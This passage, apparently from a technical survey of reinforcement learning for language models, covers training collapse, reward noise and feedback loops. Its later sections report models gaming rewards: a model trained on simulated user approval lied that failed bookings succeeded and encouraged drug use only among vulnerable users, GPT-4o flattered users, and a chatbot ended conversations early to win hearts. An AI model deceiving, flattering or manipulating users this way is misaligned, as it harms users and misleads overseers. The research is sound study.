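Attempts to rescue the 5.8-pass version lowered its peak. A KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 reduced it from 52.7% to 46.1%. Label smoothing, which spreads some probability over every token during imitation, reduced it to 21.4%, even though it raised entropy and increased the success rate before GRPO to 60%. Higher entropy is not enough by itself, because the extra variety was spread over all tokens, whether or not they led to correct programs.

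### Biases towards length and difficulty

Some trouble comes from the way GRPO divides an answer's advantage evenly among its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 when the answer has 100 tokens and −0.00058 when it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favours short correct answers over long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO.

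Researchers had often taken the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may also have contributed to this growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their argument with a result from a related training method. A model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers.

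GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives very easy and very hard problems more weight. This division raises the influence of a group with one correct answer in eight from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on Big-Math, it raises extreme problems' share of the total signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not decline. The benefit of removing the difficulty bias is less clear. In a simplified simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled. The bias changes which problems the training favours, which some trainers may want.

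### One method crowds out the rest

A model's answers can differ in wording and still all use the same method. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that the loss of distinct methods causes late collapses. They start from the fact that all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so training on one answer also changes the probability of others. For answers i and j, they define the coupling

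K = Uᵢ · Uⱼ

where U is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. Training on answer j changes the log probability of answer i by about the learning rate times j's advantage times K.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and three answers had the directions (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 1). The first answer has a coupling of 4 with the second and −1 with the third. If the first is correct with an advantage of 1.73, an update with a learning rate of 0.01 makes the second about 7% more likely and the third about 2% less likely, even if that third answer is also correct.

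Huang, Xu and Li define a strategy as a group of answers that reinforce each other and have similar couplings with all other answers. On a set of mathematics problems, answers that used the same recognisable method were much more strongly coupled than answers that used different methods.

Their first theorem covers GRPO, DAPO and another variant, GSPO. It states that if accuracy stays between 0 and 1, then for any given question the model will very probably come to put nearly all its probability on a single strategy. The proof assumes that

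learning rate ≪ clipping limit < 1 ≪ answer length ≪ 1/learning rate ≪ (answer length)³

Aphale and Liu used a learning rate of one millionth. With that rate and answers of 1,000 tokens, the last three quantities are a thousand, a million and a billion, so the assumption is realistic. The concentration should take far fewer steps than there are tokens in an answer.

The second theorem gives a minimum for the number of usable strategies across a test:

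constant × m × N^(P − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any question had at the start, N is the number of questions, P is the accuracy, and γ is an upper bound on how often an answer to one question would happen to be right for another. The theorem requires γ to be small. With m = 4, N = 500 and γ close to 0, the model needs about 48 times the constant in strategies for 40% accuracy, and about 577 times the constant for 80%. Huang, Xu and Li conclude that training keeps removing strategies until the model has too few to sustain its accuracy, which then collapses.

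This step is the weakest part of the argument. If strategies for different questions count separately, a model with one strategy per question still has 500 of them. Whether that is too few depends on an unspecified constant in the theorem. Huang, Xu and Li add a separate argument about how much entropy training can remove. They also expect some runs to escape, because the outcome in the first theorem is very probable but not certain.

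Their warning index doesn't depend on the theorems being exactly right. For each answer in a group, it takes the direction v in which the model's logits would have to move to make the answer more likely, and computes

|v₁ + v₂ + …|² / (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + …)

The index is 1 for eight directions of equal length at right angles to one another, and 8 for eight identical directions. The alarm threshold of 1.013 comes from measurements on models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early, well before accuracy fell. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, a loss of strategies need not cause a collapse, because each question has only four options. An answer to one question is therefore often right for another, which violates the second theorem's assumption.

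Huang, Xu and Li tested five existing training recipes on Qwen and Phi models and saw accuracy fall abruptly in both families. Their own method, Mesh Learning, has another model suggest four approaches to each training question. It then penalises training if the correct answers from one approach gain probability faster than those from the others. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the best existing recipe. That gain of 13.4 points was the largest, but it amounts to four questions on a 30-question test. The largest gain for Phi was 11.5 points, on GPQA. Without the penalty, the suggested approaches brought little or no improvement.

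Two of the five recipes collapsed even though they penalised divergence from the original model. A third theorem gives a reason. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose two strategies start equally likely and one succeeds 10 percentage points more often. With β at 0.1, the better strategy ends up with 73% of the probability. With β at 0.01, it becomes 22,000 times as likely as the other. A fixed penalty therefore can't always preserve variety, because a large enough difference in reward will overwhelm it. A stronger penalty would preserve more, but it would also slow learning. If both strategies always succeed, their rewards are equal and the best policy keeps them equally likely.

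### Two programs with different probabilities

These explanations all assume that the training software works as intended. In practice, a fast program generates the answers and another program, the trainer, calculates the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. If these probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7. The trainer treats the answers as samples from its own policy, but they come from a slightly different one, so the data are off-policy, as they are for a DQN agent that learns from old experience.

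*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traced much of this mismatch to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. BF16 covers a huge range of values, but the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in the older FP16 format. FP16 can't represent anything above about 66,000 and rounds very small numbers to zero, so training with it requires rescaling the calculations, which standard software already does.

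Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which their model already solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so that they could distinguish failures caused by numerical faults from those caused by difficult data. A sound training method should be able to reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems.

| Training method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
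| GRPO | BF16 | 73% or 84%, depending on the software | Yes |
| GRPO with a capped correction for each token | BF16 | 82% or 88% | Yes |
| GRPO with a correction for each whole answer | BF16 | 95% | No, but slow |
| Simple policy gradient with an uncapped correction | FP16 | 99% | No |

The corrections use importance weights, which multiply each update by the token's probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generating program. If the generating program gives a token 1% and the training program gives it 5%, the token appears too rarely in the data, so its weight is 5. Large weights make the updates noisy. One remedy caps the weights, for example at 3, and another discards any answer whose weight exceeds the cap. Even a perfect correction leaves a gap in deployment, because users receive answers from the generating program, but the model was optimised for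 the training program.

Qi and colleagues also kept BF16 for training but generated answers with 32-bit numbers. The runs no longer collapsed, although generation took nearly three times as long. The reward, data and learning algorithm were unchanged, which is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse in those runs. FP16 also stabilised other models, including a 3-billion-parameter one that had become unstable after about 150 steps with BF16.

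The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, or experts, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding explains most of the small disagreements in such models, while different choices of expert greatly increase the number of extreme ones. With exact importance weights, these rare extremes raised the upper bound on the error in the updates to more than twenty times its value without weights.

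A fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. If the training program gives a token probability p, and its odds for that token are k times the other program's, the token's weight is p + (1 − p)k. When k is 3, a token with a probability of 10% gets a weight of 2.8, and one with a probability of 99% gets only 1.02. A cap of 2 therefore lowers the first weight but not the second, even though the odds differ by the same factor. Yu and colleagues instead cap k, which limits the weight to 1 + λ(1 − p), where the trainer sets λ. On three mixture-of-experts models, their method had the highest average accuracy of the corrections they compared.

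Engineers can also record which experts processed each token and force the same choices during training. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a form of this to compare a model before and after an update. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts handling the same answer changed with each update. GRPO needed the recorded choices to converge properly, but storing and sending them takes extra memory and communication.

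### Limiting each update

Even if the two programs agreed exactly, trainers usually split each batch of answers into several updates. By the last one, the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO limit this effect by clipping. For each token they compute w, its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and maximise

min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

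where A is the advantage and ε is often 0.2. Once a token in a good answer is 20% more likely, or one in a bad answer is 20% less likely, it stops contributing to the update. Clipping isn't a limit in both directions, however. If a token in a bad answer has become three times as likely, its weight is 3, not 1.2.

The upper limit mostly holds back rare tokens. It doesn't affect a token at 90%, which can't rise by 20%, but a token at 1% must stop contributing at 1.2%. DAPO therefore raises only the upper limit, commonly to 28%. If a useful token starts at 1% and reaches the limit in ten successive batches, it ends at 6.2% under the old limit and 11.8% under the new one. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn and found that entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

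Raising the upper limit has not fully solved the problem. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that a higher limit prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. It also warns of the opposite failure, in which the policy becomes so random that noise overwhelms the signal. Verma also found that a higher limit wasn't enough for a small search agent whose entropy had collapsed at step 30.

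Zheng and colleagues' method, GSPO, applies the limit to whole answers. It takes the geometric mean of w over the answer's tokens and allows it to fall 0.03% below 1 or rise 0.04% above it. Suppose one token in a correct 1,000-token answer has become five times as likely and the others haven't changed. The mean is 1.0016, so GSPO drops the whole answer from the update, whereas GRPO would drop only that token. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently. It also trained a mixture-of-experts model without using recorded expert choices. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token weights are mostly noise. But GSPO also collapsed in Huang, Xu and Li's experiments.

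Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method removes a few tokens with high covariance from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to such tokens. The table gives Cui and colleagues' average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
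| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that their estimate of each token's effect on entropy is distorted because it treats different states as equivalent. The gains could still be real even if the estimate is rough.

A more direct approach is to reward entropy itself. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage and reports better results on difficult reasoning tasks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares methods including an entropy bonus whose strength is adjusted to keep entropy above a chosen floor. Unlike clipping, an entropy bonus changes what the model learns to maximise. It favours a wider spread of answers even if the extra answers aren't useful, so too large a bonus can become a misspecified reward.

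### Which cause comes first?

Low entropy and uniform groups often accompany a collapse, but neither is enough to cause one. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the mathematics problems at the end. Qi and colleagues' FP16 run reached 99% accuracy with groups of eight, so more than 90% of its groups probably provided no learning signal, but the run didn't collapse.

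The timing of a drop in entropy may matter more than the final level. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that runs with low entropy throughout performed worse, while a difference confined to the last few steps had little effect. It also reports that numerical fixes alone achieved state-of-the-art results on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, which again suggests that some of the harm blamed on low entropy comes from the software.

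Strategy collapse and numerical mismatch are harder to separate, because both grow before accuracy falls. Zheng and colleagues found that returning to an earlier version and changing the settings often couldn't save a collapsed run, which would fit either cause. The precision experiments show that a numerical change can prevent collapse, but a more accurate format might also slow the loss of strategies. Repeating Huang, Xu and Li's runs in both number formats, while tracking their warning index, would help to separate the two. If the index still rose in FP16 but accuracy held, the loss of strategies would not be enough on its own to cause collapse. If accuracy collapsed while the two programs stayed in close agreement, collapse could happen without the mismatch.

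A run may have more than one cause of collapse. The 7-billion-parameter model that fell from 60.8% to 0.2% was using Clip-Cov, a method designed to prevent entropy collapse. As it failed, its answers grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates then contained no difference in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. This explains why the model couldn't recover, but not why its answers began to grow.

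## How much error in the reward can training tolerate?

Automatic checkers make mistakes. A buggy program can pass a test suite that never triggers the bug, and an answer checker can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. The harm depends on how many errors there are and whether they repeat.

Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random. A wrong answer then earns the reward 10% of the time and a correct answer 90% of the time, so training still favours the correct one. Over many attempts, these random errors partly average out. If the checker instead accepts one particular wrong answer every time, more attempts won't correct the error. A model can learn to produce that answer, so a systematic error can do more damage than its frequency suggests.

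Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites one experiment on random errors and one on systematic errors. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts at random, drawing new flips on each pass through the data, and found that flipping up to 15% of them did little harm to training. Egashira and colleagues gave a model systematic false positives in arithmetic. The results ranged from a plateau to a collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

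### The threshold for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated how much random error GRPO can tolerate. They describe a checker by its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it passes, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it passes. The outcome depends on the difference:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that passes correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and one that passes wrong answers more often has a negative J. If p is the share of wrong answers that the model gives to a problem, the simplest version of the theory has p changing at the rate

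−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model gives some answers of each kind. The sign of J therefore decides whether wrong answers become rarer, stay as common as before, or take over.

If a model solves a problem half the time, and the checker passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, then J is 0.7, the average reward is 0.55 and σ is about 0.50. Correct answers have an average advantage of +0.70 and wrong ones −0.70. With a learning rate of 1, the share of wrong answers initially falls at 8.8 percentage points per unit of training time, compared with 12.5 for a perfect checker.

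If the checker instead passes 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1. The average reward is still 0.55 at the start, but correct answers now have an average advantage of −0.10 and wrong ones +0.10. The share of wrong answers starts to rise at 1.3 points per unit of time, and further training makes the model worse. A designer can't tell which of the two checkers is in use from the initial average reward, because it is the same for both.

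Rad and colleagues tested the theory by randomly changing the verdicts of a test suite for Python problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
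| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change is in the direction the theory predicts. The fall at −0.1 may be partly due to answers that ran past the length limit, because the software gave them a reward of 0 even if they were on course to be correct.

The two checkers with a J of 0.3 show why false positives can be worse than false negatives. At the model's starting accuracy, the checker that passes 70% of wrong answers would pass about 74 answers in 100, 61 of them wrong. The checker that passes only 30% of correct answers would pass about four in 100, all of them correct. With so few passes, about 73% of groups of eight would contain no passing answer, leaving the model nothing to learn from, which may explain why this checker's lead was small.

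Rad and colleagues argue that when J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the model's final performance. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their experiments support the threshold at J = 0 better than the claim about final performance, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier ones were still behind. When J is negative, a KL penalty can stop the decline partway but can't make the checker useful.

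### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has a J of 0, so it should teach the model nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The model's accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
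|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers gives a negative J, yet accuracy rose by 24.1 points. Rad and colleagues' formula covers only the problems used in training, not habits that carry over to other problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still encouraged mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to present its answer in a readable form to earn the reward.

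Spurious rewards, which have little or no connection to correctness, nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something particular to Qwen. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for a little under half of the gain.

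Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so amplifying a habit helps only if the model is good at it.

A random reward produces advantages that average zero, so it is unclear how it could amplify anything. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping is responsible, because it favours tokens that are already likely. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs could still improve or worsen by chance.

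### Memorised test answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

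Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. These results fit the threshold theory much better than the MATH-500 results do. The comparison between correct and random rewards is imperfect because the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers, while the random one was always 0 or 1.

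Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest that memorisation contributed to the gains. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identified layers in the models that are involved in switching from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

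Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base model did much worse when they put questions in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

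Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report such gains in Llama and QwQ models too. They also calculated that the direct bias from clipping is too small to give a meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, but this doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The conflict between these results is unresolved.

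In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that large gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect real improvements in ability. The evidence therefore gives designers little reason to tolerate a random reward, but good reason to run one as a control, because if a new reward does no better on the same model, the model may have learned nothing from it.

### Errors that repeat

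The false positives in real test suites are usually systematic, because the same buggy program passes the same weak tests every time. Zhang measured their effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and an otherwise identical set used stricter tests, about 105 per task.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But after 400 steps, the models trained on the stricter tests were only 0.20 points better on new tasks, and the analysis ruled out with 95% confidence an advantage of more than 0.75 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives that had earned a reward and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them, so errors in the stricter tests don't fully explain the small effect.

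The share of false positives stayed near its starting level throughout training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of buggy programs. A buggy program that passes earns no more than a correct one, so training should not favor buggy programs unless the model already writes them more often than correct ones. Zhang's runs were short and the models were small, although a run twice as long also showed no growth.

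In a longer run, an error can stay rare for thousands of steps and then spread. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for the right format. The format reward required a marked thinking section and a marked answer section but didn't check how many, while the final evaluation accepted only one of each. The model began to split its reasoning into several thinking sections, which earned the full format reward but failed the evaluation.

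| Training step | Malformed answers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125% |
| 2,000 | 2.75% |
| 2,500 | 6.875% |
| 3,000 | 46.625% |

The error rate doubled about every 430 steps up to step 2,000, and about every 180 steps between steps 2,500 and 3,000. A designer who stopped checking at step 2,000 would have seen only a minor fault. The model earned no extra reward for the additional sections, but it wasn't penalised for them either, so training could reinforce them whenever they appeared in a correct answer. The KL penalty used in the runs did not prevent the rise in errors.

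Wang and colleagues' method adds a temporary second output layer that produces more varied answers during training. To test its resistance to malformed answers, they inserted extra thinking sections into successful answers for ten steps. The share of malformed answers then rose to 0.875% with GRPO and stayed at zero with the new method. This is weak evidence because the difference is small and they tracked the models for only 100 steps. A simpler remedy is to have the format reward check the number of thinking sections.

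### False feedback in networks and people

Schonfeld and Wisnia (2026), in *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap*, compared how networks and people respond to false feedback. Their model has a fast process that follows feedback and a slower one that follows the truth. After a change of size Δ in the task, the gap between them at time t is

Δ × (e^(−slow rate × t) − e^(−fast rate × t))

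With a change of 1, a fast rate of 0.5 and a slow rate of 0.1, the gap is about 0.53 after four trials and 0.14 after 20. If the two rates are equal, there is no gap.

In one set of experiments, networks learned to classify data in which 40% of the labels were false. Ordinary networks increasingly memorised the false labels, so the gap grew between their accuracy on the training data and their accuracy on new data. Networks with a restricted structure memorised less.

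In another experiment, 292 people chose between two options that paid off 75% and 25% of the time, and the better option changed periodically. After each change, people followed recent feedback too closely for a few trials, then recovered after about ten on average. People with larger initial gaps recovered faster, whereas networks with larger gaps did worse on new data.

The tasks may explain much of this difference. People received a new random outcome on every trial, so later evidence could correct a misleading one. The networks were trained repeatedly on the same false labels, much as a coding model is scored repeatedly by the same weak tests. They also learned from labels rather than rewards. The formula predicts that the gap eventually closes, so it doesn't explain why the networks' gap kept growing. Schonfeld and Wisnia claim only that the same measurement applies to networks and people,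 not that the two share a mechanism.

### What a checker's accuracy figure leaves out

If half of the answers used to test the checker are correct, the checker's accuracy is (1 + J)/2. An accuracy of 85% then means J is 0.7, well above the threshold for random errors. With any other mix of answers, accuracy can be misleading.

Suppose a model solves hard problems 10% of the time. A checker that passes 5% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones is about 85% accurate, because it rejects nearly everything and most answers are wrong. Its J is −0.01, so training with it would slowly make the model worse. A checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones is 71% accurate, but its J is 0.5, so it is the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

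A checker can have a good overall J and still be consistently wrong on some problems. If it is perfect on 85% of problems and reversed on the other 15%, its average J is 0.7. The model would improve on most problems and get worse on the rest. Designers therefore need to know both error rates for each type of problem, and whether the same wrong answer passes every time.

Zhang's method can find some of these errors before training. It samples 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counts those that pass the weak tests but fail the stricter ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but not how much harm those rewards would do.

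The figures also need updating as the model changes. In Wang and colleagues' run, the format check wrongly accepted about one answer in 800 at step 100 and nearly half of all answers at step 3,000, although the check had not changed.

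## What happens when an agent's output shapes its later rewards?

In the experiments on checker errors, the checker stayed the same while the model changed. In practice the reward often changes too, because it depends on what the agent has already produced. Users react to a chatbot's answers, and its developers train the next version on those reactions. Developers can also use a model's answers to train its successor, or the reward model that will score that successor.

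A feedback loop between an agent's output and its later rewards can correct a fault or amplify it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers show some bad habit, and each round of training multiplies that share by the same factor. Ten rounds would reduce the share to about 0.001% if the factor is 0.5, or raise it to about 58% if the factor is 1.5. The factor depends on whether anything in the loop penalizes the habit. Users who receive broken code complain, so the reward for broken code falls. But users who receive flattery may approve of it, and a model that grades its own answers rewards whatever it already does most.

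### The goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for one style of writing. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look alarming at the time because a single mention in an answer is harmless.

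A bigger rise in creature mentions with GPT-5.4 led to a second investigation. Many of the mentions came from conversations in which the user had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions were to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness, which explained part of the pattern. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

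The company then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for a Nerdy style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This reward was applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as mentions rose in answers written with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without them. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers with these words went from 2% to 8%, the share of other answers with them might go from 0.02% to 0.08%.

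OpenAI describes a loop of five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Engineers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins often. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

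OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. They rose again in GPT-5.5, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI gave its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to talk about creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction suppresses the habit in Codex without removing it from the model.

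There is good evidence that the Nerdy reward started the habit. It is less clear how much the reused answers added, because OpenAI reports no comparison run that kept the reward but left those answers out.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

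OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. Lowering that weight to 60% puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

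OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model. But its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a flaw in those ratings could raise both the training reward and the test result.

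In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, goes further in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the company made several changes at once, so the account can't establish what effect the ratings would have had alone.

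### Training on approval

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations with the simulated users, the users rated them, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

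In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error the users could not see. They rated the model poorly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds it learned to claim the booking had succeeded, talk users out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug abuse and gave good ratings to a model that encouraged it. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

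Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and to encourage only them. Suppose sound advice gets an average rating of 0.8 from most users and 0.3 from the vulnerable 2%, while encouragement gets 0.2 and 0.9. Giving everyone sound advice averages 0.790, and switching to encouragement for just the 2% raises the average to 0.802, the highest possible score. The difference is so small that a developer watching average approval would probably miss it.

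Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before training. Adding conventional safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the original model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

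The simulated users were vulnerable by design, and the researchers concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, which give a manipulative strategy more time to succeed. Training on these longer conversations was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not increase significantly over the level seen with one or two exchanges. Because this instability limited the damage from a bad reward, more stable training methods could make the problem worse.

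*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder form of approval on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can mark an answer with a heart, and about one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

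| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers, up from 100. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to end conversations that users had not finished, sometimes saying goodbye on every turn, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model had looked very reliable before this training, because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier chatbots that had not trained on hearts.

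Another round of training might correct the fault. If users don't give hearts to premature goodbyes, fresh data would weaken the link between "bye" and hearts, though Han and colleagues did not test this. Flattery would be harder to correct this way, because the people it misleads may keep approving of it.

Users have a better chance of noticing failure in coding. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

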